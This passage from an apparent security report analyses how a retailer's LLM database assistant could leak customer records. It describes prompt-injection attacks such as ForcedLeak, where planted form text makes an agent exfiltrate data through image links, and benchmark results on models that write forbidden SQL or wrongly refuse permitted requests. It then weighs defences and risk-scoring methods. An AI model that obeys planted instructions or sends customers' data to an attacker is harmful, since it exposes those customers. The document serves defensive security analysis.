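The third case, known as ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Noma Security found that an outsider could plant instructions in the description field of Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce enquiry form that companies put on their public websites. As Information Security Buzz explains, the instructions took effect when an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry.

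Willison identifies the channel for the stolen data as an image. The model's reply includes an image link with the data written into its web address. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's server. Salesforce had a list of permitted sites to prevent this, but the list still included an expired domain that an attacker could have taken over.

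Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, reports that the flaw scored 9.4 on the industry's ten-point severity scale and affected only organisations that used Web-to-Lead. Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The company told Salesforce Ben, a news site for its users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches close that channel but do not by themselves prevent a model from following planted instructions.

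All three cases are researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts. In their later article, Pedro and colleagues say that public reports of attackers destroying customer databases through injected SQL are still rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose few incidents and the technology is new. But they cite three entries in public vulnerability databases for frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering.

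### Which details leak, and during which tasks

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks* tests whether an agent that has read a customer's data will send it to an attacker. The researchers used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of security tests, and planted text telling the agent to email personal details to an outside address. On average, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the six models tested, and 40% of the time on Llama 4 (17B).

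Success depended heavily on the type of data requested. Planted text with no request for a password succeeded in 93% of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4. Requests for a password alone always failed on every model except Llama 4. Requests for a password and one other detail succeeded more often, but the agent often sent only the other detail, which still counted as a success. GPT-3.5 sent the password in 18.75% of these tests and Llama 4 in 12.5%.

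These models are now old, but the pattern is a warning to the retailer. A model may have learned in training to protect passwords, but names, addresses and purchases look like ordinary business data, and the retailer's assistant handles them all day.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* also reports an average attack success rate of about 15% for GPT-4o on a larger set of 48 tasks. The rate was higher when the customer had asked about account information, profile details or security settings, and lower when she had asked for a payment. The researchers attribute this to planted instructions working better when they resemble the user's own request. If they are right, a support assistant is more vulnerable, because most of its work is finding personal details and passing them on.

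Two defences stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but neither did so on the larger set. Repeating the user's request after every tool call became much less effective. Scanning the data for planted instructions kept the attack success rate close to zero, but the agent completed far fewer of its normal tasks.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted text correctly named both the user and the model, with the success rate rising from 12.7% to 16.8% in a test on the original tasks. A customer could learn a support agent's name from the signature on an earlier email.

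The benchmark's agent could leak only what it had already seen while helping one customer, so the benchmark does not measure bulk extraction. A 20% success rate means a 20% chance of leaking some of that customer's details, not the loss of 20% of a database.

### The smallest of three limits

The loss from one injected request cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities, each counted in people:

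loss ≤ min(A, M, C)

A is the number of people whose records the reader may access, M is the number whose records the model reads, and C is the number whose details the channel can carry. In direct injection, A is determined by the service account's access.

The retailer's support staff are allowed to look up any of its 100,000 customers, so A is 100,000. If the assistant can run four queries per question and each returns up to 50 customers, M is 200. A name and email address together take about 50 characters. The table uses invented capacities for four channels.

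| Channel | Capacity in characters | C | Most people affected per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's screen only | none reaches the attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Web address of one image | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Note on the attacker's own complaint | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Email | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 200 |

The amount the model reads limits how many people's records an attacker can extract by email, so a smaller attachment limit would make no difference unless it were very small. A single image can carry only 40 people's records, so there the channel sets the limit. But if one reply can contain ten images, together they can carry 400 people's records, and the limit is again the 200 that the model can read. An assessor therefore has to add up the capacity of every channel the assistant can use.

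These limits apply to each question. If staff questions bring up the planted complaint 30 times a day, and the assistant sends different customers' details each time, one image per reply could carry the details of 1,200 people a day. A cumulative quota helps, although it counts against the employee and not the attacker. With a quota of 60 customers a day, one employee's questions could expose no more than 60 people a day. Once the quota ran out, the innocent employee would be unable to work, but her report of the problem might alert the retailer to the attack.

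The smallest limit differs between cases. The banking agent had read only one customer's data, so M was one. In the Supabase case, the developer's login made A the whole database. Salesforce's patch was designed to reduce C to zero for untrusted web addresses. Willison argues that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest part of such an attack to remove. Removing it would be harder in a ticketing system like ServiceNow, where the data stayed inside the product and the attacker read it in her own ticket.

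Read-only access is more useful against this kind of attack than against someone who pages through a table. It prevents the assistant from copying data into a ticket, but not from sending it out through email or images. Customers who attack the assistant directly can get the data in its chat replies. The retailer can't block those replies without shutting down the assistant, so it has to reduce A or M instead.

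### Four defences and their measured effect

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain and tested them against their own attacks. Together, the four stopped every attack in the study.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Allows only queries that read data | Direct and planted attempts to change data |
| Query rewriting | Replaces a sensitive table with the current user's rows before the query runs | Copying the users table; claiming to be another user |
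| Preloading | Puts the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Copying the users table; claiming to be another user |
| Guard model | Has a second model inspect query results before the main model reads them | Planted text that falsifies answers or triggers extra queries |

Query checking added an average of 0.7 milliseconds and rewriting added 1.87, too little to notice in a chat. Rewriting would work well for the retailer's customers, because a customer's query for every email address would return only their own. It would do little to limit support staff, who are allowed to see every customer's rows. In the researchers' version of preloading, the model could still query the database if the preloaded data did not answer the question, so a developer who wants a firm limit would have to remove that access.

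The guard is the only one of the four defenses that looks for planted text. The researchers tested three designs on 60 malicious texts written by their analysts. With GPT-3.5, the guard detected 55% of the texts when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it had to write down its reasoning first. GPT-4 did better with the first design (98%) but worse with the third (93%). Rebuff, a general-purpose injection detector, detected 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

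Adding a small classifier in front of the guard reduced the time for all 60 texts from 147 seconds to 64. The paper gives an average of 0.43 seconds per check, but 64 seconds for 60 texts is slightly more than one second each. Either delay would be acceptable in a support chat.

The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 200 false alarms in 10,000 questions. GPT-4 also wrote the harmless results, so they may be tidier than real complaints, which often contain demands and instructions.

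On a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, the guard detected 99.55% and missed about five. A language model had generated many of the 1,120 by varying the analysts' texts, so the result is weaker evidence of how the guard would handle entirely new wording. Even if the rate held, an attacker could submit 1,000 different complaints through the retailer's form. If each had an independent 0.45% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 99%. The real figure could be much lower, because near-copies would tend to pass or fail together. But one success may be enough to expose customers' records, and the number of customers affected depends on the permissions, queries and channels behind the guard.

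## Access control, query checks and monitoring across queries

The retailer can limit a loss at five points between its database and the person asking.

| Where the control acts | Loss it limits | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can reach | Any loss through the assistant, whoever attacks | Someone widens the assistant's access to add a feature |
| What the asker may read | Records of people the asker has no reason to see | A privileged login bypasses the rule, or the rule relies on an identity that the asker can change |
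| Which requests may run | Data taken by unexpected queries or planted text | A permitted query reveals the protected fact |
| What may leave in an answer | Details that a reply, link or email can carry | The detail takes a form that the filter does not recognise |
| What one user has received in total | Records taken through many permitted requests | The attacker spreads the requests over several accounts |

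The first two controls work without having to recognise an attack. If the assistant cannot read a record, it does not matter whether the request was a trick, a mistake or an ordinary question. The other three mostly deal with data the asker is allowed to read, where honest and dishonest use can look alike.

### What the assistant can reach

The most reliable control is to give the assistant no access to the data. In December 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator. The chatbot had no link to customer data, so an attacker could not use the flaws to reach passengers' records.

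Many of the retailer's customers ask about opening hours, returns or delivery charges, which an assistant can answer without database access. It can also handle some questions about orders this way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that can respond with a link to the customer's last order. On the retailer's site, that link would open a page that checks the customer's login as usual, and the model would never receive the order's details.

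Where the assistant does need the database, administrators can still limit its login to the tables required for support questions. If the login cannot read the payroll table, for example, the assistant cannot leak salaries from it, whatever query the model writes.

This control tends to fail gradually. A manager asks for order tracking in the public chatbot, a developer connects the orders table, and a flaw that was only embarrassing can now expose customers' data. The retailer should therefore retest the assistant whenever it gains access to new data, because the old severity scores were based on it having no data worth stealing.

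### What the asker may read

Row-level security makes the database check each record against the identity of the person asking. In PostgreSQL, a policy for the retailer's customers could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = signed_in_customer());
```

The first command turns on row-level security for the orders table. The second lets a query read only the rows whose customer number matches that of the signed-in customer, which `signed_in_customer()` returns. The retailer would have to write that function.

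Suppose a customer asks for all orders from 2023 and the model leaves out the condition on the customer number. The database applies the condition anyway and returns only her orders. A repair loop that removes filters until it finds rows can no longer reach other customers' orders. Claiming in the chat to be another person does not give her access to that person's orders, because the function does not read the chat.

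The function must get the customer number from a source that the model's SQL cannot alter. A common shortcut is to store the number in a session setting, but PostgreSQL lets ordinary queries change such settings. With free text-to-SQL, the retailer would need something stronger, such as a signed token that the function verifies. By default, PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and the table's owner from these policies, so the service account must be neither. The Supabase demonstration depended on a login that bypassed row-level security. Developers can also forget to protect copies of the table made for reports.

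Support staff need a different policy because they help many customers. The retailer could let each employee read only the records of customers whose open tickets she is handling. If she has 40 open tickets, a planted complaint that hijacks her assistant can expose 40 customers' records instead of 100,000. This is less convenient, since she must open a ticket before she can help someone who telephones. The policy also fails if she can open tickets for anyone, so the retailer would have to record who opens them and why.

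Row-level security can produce misleading answers. If a customer asks how many people bought a certain meter, the database counts only the purchases she is allowed to see and returns one or zero. The model may then present that number as the total. A good assistant would explain that it cannot answer, but to do this the model needs some information about the customer's permissions.

### Asking the model to respect roles

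Some developers put the access rules in the prompt and ask the model to refuse forbidden requests. The rules usually follow role-based access control, in which an organisation gives permissions to roles, such as sales analyst, and assigns people to those roles.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four roles for each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth very little. The paper compared a single prompt, a second model that checked the SQL against the policy, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of permitted and refused requests.

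The checker raised GPT-4o mini's F1 score for refusals on BIRD from 0.70 with a single prompt to 0.85. On Spider, it raised the accuracy of the model's SQL for permitted requests from 42% to 68%. Fine-tuning gave Mistral 7B an F1 score of 0.93 on Spider, the source of its training examples, but only 0.66 on BIRD.

The checker made more mistakes when policies were longer. Its F1 score on BIRD fell from 0.90 for policies averaging 2,700 characters to 0.69 for policies averaging 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of requests wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%. The 33% figure is doubtful because the same table gives a refusal recall of 97.4% for long policies, which means the checker missed fewer than 3% of forbidden requests. The table also gives a precision of 53%, so the 33% may instead refer to requests that the policy allowed but the checker refused.

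Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then continued with the forbidden SQL. An application that runs any SQL it finds in a reply would run this query too.

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, built a more varied test with 21,502 pairings of a question and a role. The questions came from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a benchmark that imitates work on company databases and includes requests to change data. A language model invented plausible roles for each of the 53 databases, and at least three of four expert reviewers had to approve each set. A request counts as permitted if

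Perm(Y*) ⊆ Π_r

where Y* is the reference SQL for the question, Perm(Y*) is the set of tables, columns and operations it uses, and Π_r is the set that role r may use. The tested model received the role's policy in its prompt and had to write SQL or refuse.

The table shows results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all requests. A violation is SQL that breaks the policy or answers a request the model should have refused.

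| Model | Violations: Spider | Violations: BIRD | Violations: LiveSQLBench | Wrong refusals: Spider | Wrong refusals: BIRD | Wrong refusals: LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
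| GPT-4o mini | 17.0 | 29.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These percentages understate the error rate for each type of request. About 65% of the BIRD pairings were forbidden, so GPT-5's 10.5% could mean errors on up to 16% of the forbidden requests. On LiveSQLBench, only 24% of pairings were permitted, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused more than a third of the requests it should have answered. Snowflake-R1-7b, a model specialised in writing SQL, hardly ever refused. In one example, it correctly worked out that a request required changing audit records, but instead of refusing as it should have, it wrote a query that only read them.

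However, a violation does not always disclose protected data. GPT-5 mini averaged 194 violations per run on BIRD. In about 126 of them, it used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused, so the result may have been wrong or useless without revealing anything protected. It named real, forbidden columns in about 69 cases, or 4.5% of all requests. Ordinary column permissions in the database would have blocked those queries.

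Fei and Yang also tried hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model. With DeepSeek V3.2 (coder), violations that returned the correct forbidden answer fell from 329 to 54 per run. With GPT-5 mini, they fell only from 43 to 30, and the total violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% because the model kept trying to answer with whatever columns it could see. Hiding the payroll table from the retailer's model is still sensible, but it could lead to more confident wrong answers.

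Fine-tuning reduced violations but made the model much less useful for permitted requests. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on Spider cut its violation rate there by 33 percentage points to 4.3%. The share of permitted requests that received correct, compliant SQL also dropped, from 69% to 50%, mainly because the model refused too many requests. On LiveSQLBench, this share fell to 3.5%.

The test closest to the retailer's situation was small, with 298 pairings from five databases, and used rules about rows, such as limiting a role to one region. GPT-5 violated the rules on 2.2% of requests and wrongly refused 9.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2 (coder) violated them on 50.3%. The commercial models in these tests now have successors, which may do better. But a model that violates the rules on even 2% of requests would be unacceptable as the only barrier between one customer and another, since a customer can repeat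 or reword her request.

The benchmark deliberately leaves out indirect leakage. A role might be allowed to see hourly pay and hours worked but not salaries, and a model that multiplied the two permitted columns to work out salaries would still pass. A perfect score would therefore not measure protection against the differencing and tracker attacks, for which a differential-privacy budget or a model such as SAFENLIDB is more relevant.

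These results support having the database enforce permissions and the model explain them, which Fei and Yang also recommend. In their example, a sales analyst asks for revenue per employee by department, and the database rejects the query because she is not allowed to read employee records. If the model had been told what she could access, it could have explained the rejection or offered total sales instead.

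### Constraining the SQL as the model writes it

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes another method, PCC-SQL, which prevents the model from writing some forbidden queries. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Whenever the SQL needs a column name, PCC-SQL sets the score of each forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. If no permitted column remains, the system refuses.

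The policy limits how a query can use each column. A query can use a public column anywhere but cannot use a hidden column at all. It can use some other columns only to filter or join rows, and others only inside a count, sum or average. If the retailer restricted salary to counts, sums and averages, a manager could see an average but not a list of salaries.

The researchers added such policies to Spider and BIRD and tested three open models. PCC-SQL produced no policy violations in any test. The table compares it with an ordinary prompt on Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. A request counts as answered if the SQL returned for it followed the policy and ran without error.

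| Test | Method | Violations | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Prompt only | 30.7% | 50.1% |
| Spider | PCC-SQL | 0% | 88.7% |
| BIRD | Prompt only | 15.1% | 31.9% |
| BIRD | PCC-SQL | 0% | 78.0% |

The method answered more requests because it could steer the model from a forbidden query to a permitted one, such as an average. But many of these answers were wrong. With the larger Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the SQL returned the right result for only 48.2% of the answerable questions on Spider and 18.2% on BIRD. On the two smaller models, accuracy was 5 to 18 percentage points lower than with prompting. The method used at most 10% more tokens.

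A system with zero policy violations can still leak protected information. If a manager may filter by name and average the salary column, she can ask for the average salary of one named employee. If the retailer allows product names only in filters but makes customer names public, a query can list everyone who bought a glucose meter. Both queries follow the policy. Miyamoto and colleagues exclude inference across several queries from their guarantee, but a poorly chosen policy can expose protected information in a single query.

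PCC-SQL controls access to columns but not rows, so the retailer would still need row-level security. It refuses queries that use some common SQL features it does not support, including the one that returns a running total. It also needs the model's token scores, so it cannot be used with the commercial models in the study.

A retailer that uses a commercial model can check the finished SQL instead. Miyamoto and colleagues tested a version in which software detected violations and prompted the model to try again, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.5 on Spider, violations fell from 20.4% to 0.5%, and the share of requests answered rose from 58% to 68%. Discarding any query that still failed the check should remove most or all of the remaining violations.

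### Confirmation prompts

*AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for database analysts and administrators that requires approval before it does anything risky. A language model checks whether a request involves personal information, including less obvious fields such as a mother's maiden name. If it does, the assistant shows the user a plan with a warning and waits for approval. Commands that delete a whole table require approval twice.

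The person who approves the plan is the person who made the request, so someone trying to copy the customer table will approve it. The approval prompt delays her by a few seconds and may even help her, because she can learn from it which data the assistant treats as sensitive. It reduces only the loss from mistakes, such as when an honest analyst asks for "customer data" without realising that the answer would include home addresses.

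Phan and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated user who always gave approval, which is reasonable for testing whether it can finish a task. The assistant answered 89.8% of 98 questions from Spider correctly, but the evaluation did not measure how often it noticed personal data or how often a real user would have stopped.

Confirmation is more useful against indirect injection, because the user is not the attacker. A support agent who asked for a summary of complaints might notice a request to email 200 customer records to an unknown address, but she might also approve it out of habit at the end of a long shift. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide data in an email using invisible characters.

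To stop a dishonest user, someone else has to approve the request. The retailer could require a manager's approval before any employee exports more than a certain number of records. Approval would be too slow for ordinary lookups, and it would fail if the manager colluded or approved requests without reading them.

### Designs that limit planted text

A developer can restrict what the model may do after reading a planted instruction, rather than try to detect every such instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that untrusted text should be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns for this, which the table applies to the retailer.

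| Pattern | Possible use by the retailer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result | The assistant cannot handle a request that nobody anticipated |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides which lookups and emails a task needs before it reads any complaints | Planted text can still change what a planned email contains |
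| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each complaint and returns a category from a fixed list | A planted complaint can put itself in the wrong category |
| Dual model | One model reads complaints but has no tools, while another uses tools but handles the text only as a sealed variable | The first model can still write a false or malicious summary |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the complaints | Planted text can still alter the data that the program handles |
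| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model words the answer | The message has already influenced which data the assistant fetched |

Map-reduce would suit the retailer well if managers only want to know how many complaints concern late deliveries. The model that reads each complaint can return only a category, so a planted complaint cannot make it look up a customer or send an email. If managers want written summaries, the retailer needs the dual-model pattern, which lets more of the attacker's text through.

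Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an assistant that answers questions from SQL databases. They suggest that it write the query and the analysis code in advance and that no model read the results, so that text planted in the database cannot influence a model. However, the assistant then cannot check whether the results answer the question and try again if they do not. Many text-to-SQL systems depend on this loop for their accuracy.

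Most of these patterns do little against a malicious user, who does not need to plant anything. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, the researchers recommend requiring users to sign in before the system acts on an order, or blocking access to other users' data for the whole session. This ordinary ownership check would protect our retailer more than any of the six patterns could. The ten case studies are design analyses, not experiments, so they include no attack success rates to compare with those of detectors.

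*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar principle from three business systems: a development chatbot, an email handler and a tool that converts database code. In each, the model proposes an answer or action, and ordinary software decides whether to authorise it. The retailer's model may therefore suggest a refund or a lookup, but should not decide whether the person asking is entitled to it.

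### What may leave in an answer

Controls on the answer reduce how much of the data the model has already read an attacker can take. The retailer can remove links to outside sites, block images that load from other servers and prevent the assistant from sending email to new addresses. These rules are easy to state and test. They limit the loss from planted text but not from direct requests.

The retailer can also return fewer fields. A support agent who asks whether a parcel has arrived needs the delivery status, not the customer's date of birth and full purchase history. If ordinary software fills in a fixed answer template, the model cannot add other fields. Returning fewer fields reduces the harm to each person affected by an extraction, but not the number of people affected.

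Filters that search an answer for personal details are less dependable. They let through a "yes" that reveals such a detail, and they can miss an email address if the model spells it out in words.

### What one user has received in total

A cumulative quota limits how fast a support agent can copy records through permitted requests, and monitoring may reveal that she is copying them.

The basic measure is the number of distinct customers whose records each signed-in person has received. The log should record who asked, which customers the answer covered and which ticket the lookup was for. It should cover every tool, because an agent might get half the records through the assistant and half through an ordinary search screen. Comparing lookups with tickets is more informative than counting customers alone. An agent who sees 70 customers on a busy day and has 70 tickets has probably done nothing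 wrong, but 30 customers with no tickets need an explanation. The comparison fails if an agent looks up one extra customer for each genuine one, because the excess may look like normal variation.

Runs of consecutive identifiers are a clearer warning. Customers contact the retailer in no particular order, so if it numbers them from 1 to 100,000, the chance that the next customer has a neighbouring number is about 1 in 50,000. Three neighbours in a row would be very suspicious unless the agent was working through a list from her employer. An attacker can avoid this by asking for the numbers in random order, but failed lookups are harder to avoid if the retailer has scattered its customer numbers over a much larger range.

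An attacker with several accounts can keep each one below the limit. To link them, the retailer can look for shared devices, payment cards, network addresses or sign-up times, and then apply one quota to the whole group. The records themselves may also give the accounts away. If two honest agents each help 1,800 randomly assigned customers in a month, they should have about

1,800 × 1,800 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 32

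customers in common. Two accounts that have divided the table between them would have none. The comparison works only if the retailer assigns customers at random. Honest agents who serve different regions would have no customers in common either.

### Decoy records

The retailer could also plant decoys, which are records of invented customers whom nobody has a reason to look up. Any request that returns one is suspicious. If the table has N records, of which D are decoys, the chance that someone who takes n records at random gets at least one decoy is approximately

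1 − (1 − n/N)^D

The table gives this chance for 100 decoys among 100,000 records.

| Records taken | Chance of at least one decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,800 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Decoys are therefore good at revealing bulk extraction, even when the attacker uses many accounts or asks in random order. They are almost useless against someone who wants one person's address. If each decoy has its own working email address, a message to that address can also show that someone is using a stolen copy.

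Decoy customer records work less well against selective theft. An attacker who asks only for buyers of glucose meters will miss every decoy without a glucose meter purchase, so the retailer must give its decoys realistic purchases. It must also keep them out of sales figures and mailings. Legitimate searches can return decoys by accident, especially decoys with common surnames. A decoy raises the alarm only after the system has returned it, and by then the attacker may already have thousands of real records.

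### How many alarms are false

Extraction is rare, so most alerts will be false even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose the retailer has 200 support staff who each work 250 days a year, for a total of 50,000 staff-days. On ten of those staff-days, someone copies records through a staff account. An alarm for unusually high record counts catches nine of the ten but also goes off on 1% of the honest staff-days, which is about 500 false alerts.

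Days of honest use produce about 500 false alarms, so only nine of the 509 alarms are real, or fewer than one in 50. Checking every alarm may still be worthwhile, because at about two per working day and 15 minutes each, the checks would take about 127 hours a year. But if the system automatically locked the account after each alarm, it would lock out about two innocent employees every working day.

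The retailer could reduce false alarms by investigating only if most of the lookups also lack a matching ticket. If 5% of the false alarms and eight of the nine real ones meet this second condition, 33 alarms remain and about one in four is real. The retailer then investigates 475 fewer false alarms but misses one more day of theft.

All of these rates are invented, and measured ones are hard to find. The three studies of role-based and column-based rules evaluated each request separately, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates for monitoring a user over time. Detection methods that use decoys, linked accounts or runs of identifiers also have no published tests on working database assistants. Small test sets can't show that false alarms are rare. Grynets and colleagues evaluated their email system's guardrails on 29 labelled cases. Even if all 29 had been harmless and the guardrails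 had blocked none, the true rate of false blocks could still have been about 10%. The retailer would need around 300 honest staff-days without a false alarm to show that its alarm goes off on no more than about 1% of honest days. It could get a first estimate with little effort by running the alarm on last year's logs before anyone has to respond to it.

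## How published assessments rank these risks

The retailer cannot build every control at once, so it has to decide which risks to address first. OWASP publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications that use language models, and several research teams have scored individual attacks or whole threat scenarios. A threat scenario is a named attacker, route, asset and outcome, scored as one unit. None of these assessments ranks exactly the four risks of bulk extraction, PII leakage, prompt injection and sensitive queries, but they are still useful if the retailer checks what each score measures.

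### OWASP's top ten

OWASP (2024) said it compiled its 2025 list through brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. It ranked prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. The two entries overlap because prompt injection is a technique and disclosure is one of its possible outcomes. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal data, credentials, health records and business secrets. It warns that attackers may use prompt injection to bypass a prompt's rules about what the model can reveal.

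OWASP's August 2026 edition was the first to compare the vote with real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) adds that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.

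The table shows that the top two risks did not change. Its last column gives the three groups into which the new edition sorts the risks, as described in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026).

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Entry point |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Impact |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Entry point |
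| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Entry point |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Impact |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Impact |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Amplifier |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Amplifier |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Amplifier |

The groups partly address an old complaint that such lists mix techniques with outcomes. An attack enters through an entry point, an amplifier makes it worse, and the resulting harm is an impact. But the list still ranks all ten risks in a single order, placing prompt injection above disclosure even though the first is an entry point and the second is an impact.

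OWASP's list has no separate entry for bulk extraction. If the retailer's assistant returns any customer's record to anyone who supplies a number, the fault is closest to excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. The result is sensitive information disclosure. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption includes a quota on requests from a single source. A quota on requests is a weaker limit than a quota on distinct records.

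Sensitive queries have no entry either, and PII leakage is one part of the disclosure entry. Only prompt injection therefore has a clear rank of its own on OWASP's scale, and the other three risks all fall under disclosure.

### The vote and the incidents

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's 2026 top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks appear in public databases. This is plausible, but the low count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or if companies kept successful attacks quiet. OWASP would need figures for attempts as well as successes to tell these explanations apart.

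How incidents are classified could also affect the ranking. The ForcedLeak flaw, which let an attacker use a planted Salesforce enquiry to send data out through an image link, fits prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. In the new edition, improper output handling includes software that automatically loads outside content named in a model's reply. If each incident counts only once, whoever classifies the incidents decides which of the three risks moves up.

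The published weights do not fully explain the order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would score

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

while a risk that came second in both would score 2 and overtake it. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, or let its reasoning about defences override the arithmetic. Invicti calls the defense effect the main reason that prompt injection stayed on top. The first place is therefore mostly the opinion of practitioners. That opinion deserves respect, but it is not a measurement.

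Disclosure and excessive agency have better support. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents match closely for disclosure. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says the two match most clearly for excessive agency. Zenity sponsors such work and sells security for AI agents, but the retailer has its own reason to take both entries seriously, because an assistant with a powerful service account combines them.

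The OWASP list covers only models that are components of an application, and a separate list covers agents that call tools, keep memories between sessions and act on their own. The retailer's customer assistant could fall under either list, and its staff assistant, which reads complaints and may send email, probably needs both.

### Turning judgements into numbers

OWASP's list applies to language-model applications in general. To rank the risks of one system, assessors usually estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, then combine the two:

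risk = likelihood × impact

If likelihood and impact each have three levels, numbered 1 to 3, multiplying them gives a score of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. A table of these scores is called a risk matrix. It is easy to read, but very different risks can share a score. The retailer's assistant might often quote an out-of-date delivery time, which has high likelihood and low impact (3 × 1), and might very occasionally leak the whole customer table, which has low likelihood and high impact (1 × 3). Both risks score 3. The numbers also stand for levels, not amounts, so a score of 9 does not mean three times the loss of a score of 3.

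DREAD, another widely used method, averages five factors, each scored out of 10:

DREAD = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) ÷ 5

Reproducibility is how reliably an attack works, exploitability is how easy it is to carry out, and discoverability is how easily someone can find the weakness. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) score indirect prompt injection at 8, 8, 8, 7 and 6, an average of 7.4.

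The rating for the number of people affected makes up only a fifth of the score. Raising that rating from 1 to 10 adds 1.8 points, so a small difference in the other factors can offset this. The table gives invented scores for two scenarios at the retailer.

| Factor | A customer looks up a neighbour's order because there is no ownership check | A thief copies all 100,000 records through a stolen staff account |
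|---|---|---|
| Damage | 7 | 9 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 7 |
| Exploitability | 9 | 5 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 9 | 5 |
| DREAD score | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The equal scores have some basis, since the neighbour's lookup is much easier and could happen every day. But the retailer would have to notify one person after the lookup and 100,000 after the theft, and it cannot distinguish the two risks by their final scores.

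OWASP's Risk Rating, which is separate from its top ten, uses more factors. Eight of them concern likelihood, such as the attacker's skill and motive, the opportunity, and the chance of detection. The impact factors used by Mansour Bahar and Wazan are loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, financial damage, damage to reputation, breach of regulations and violation of privacy. For indirect prompt injection, the likelihood factors average 6.5 and the impact factors about 5.9. The researchers' overall score of 3.8 matches

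score = average likelihood × average impact ÷ 10

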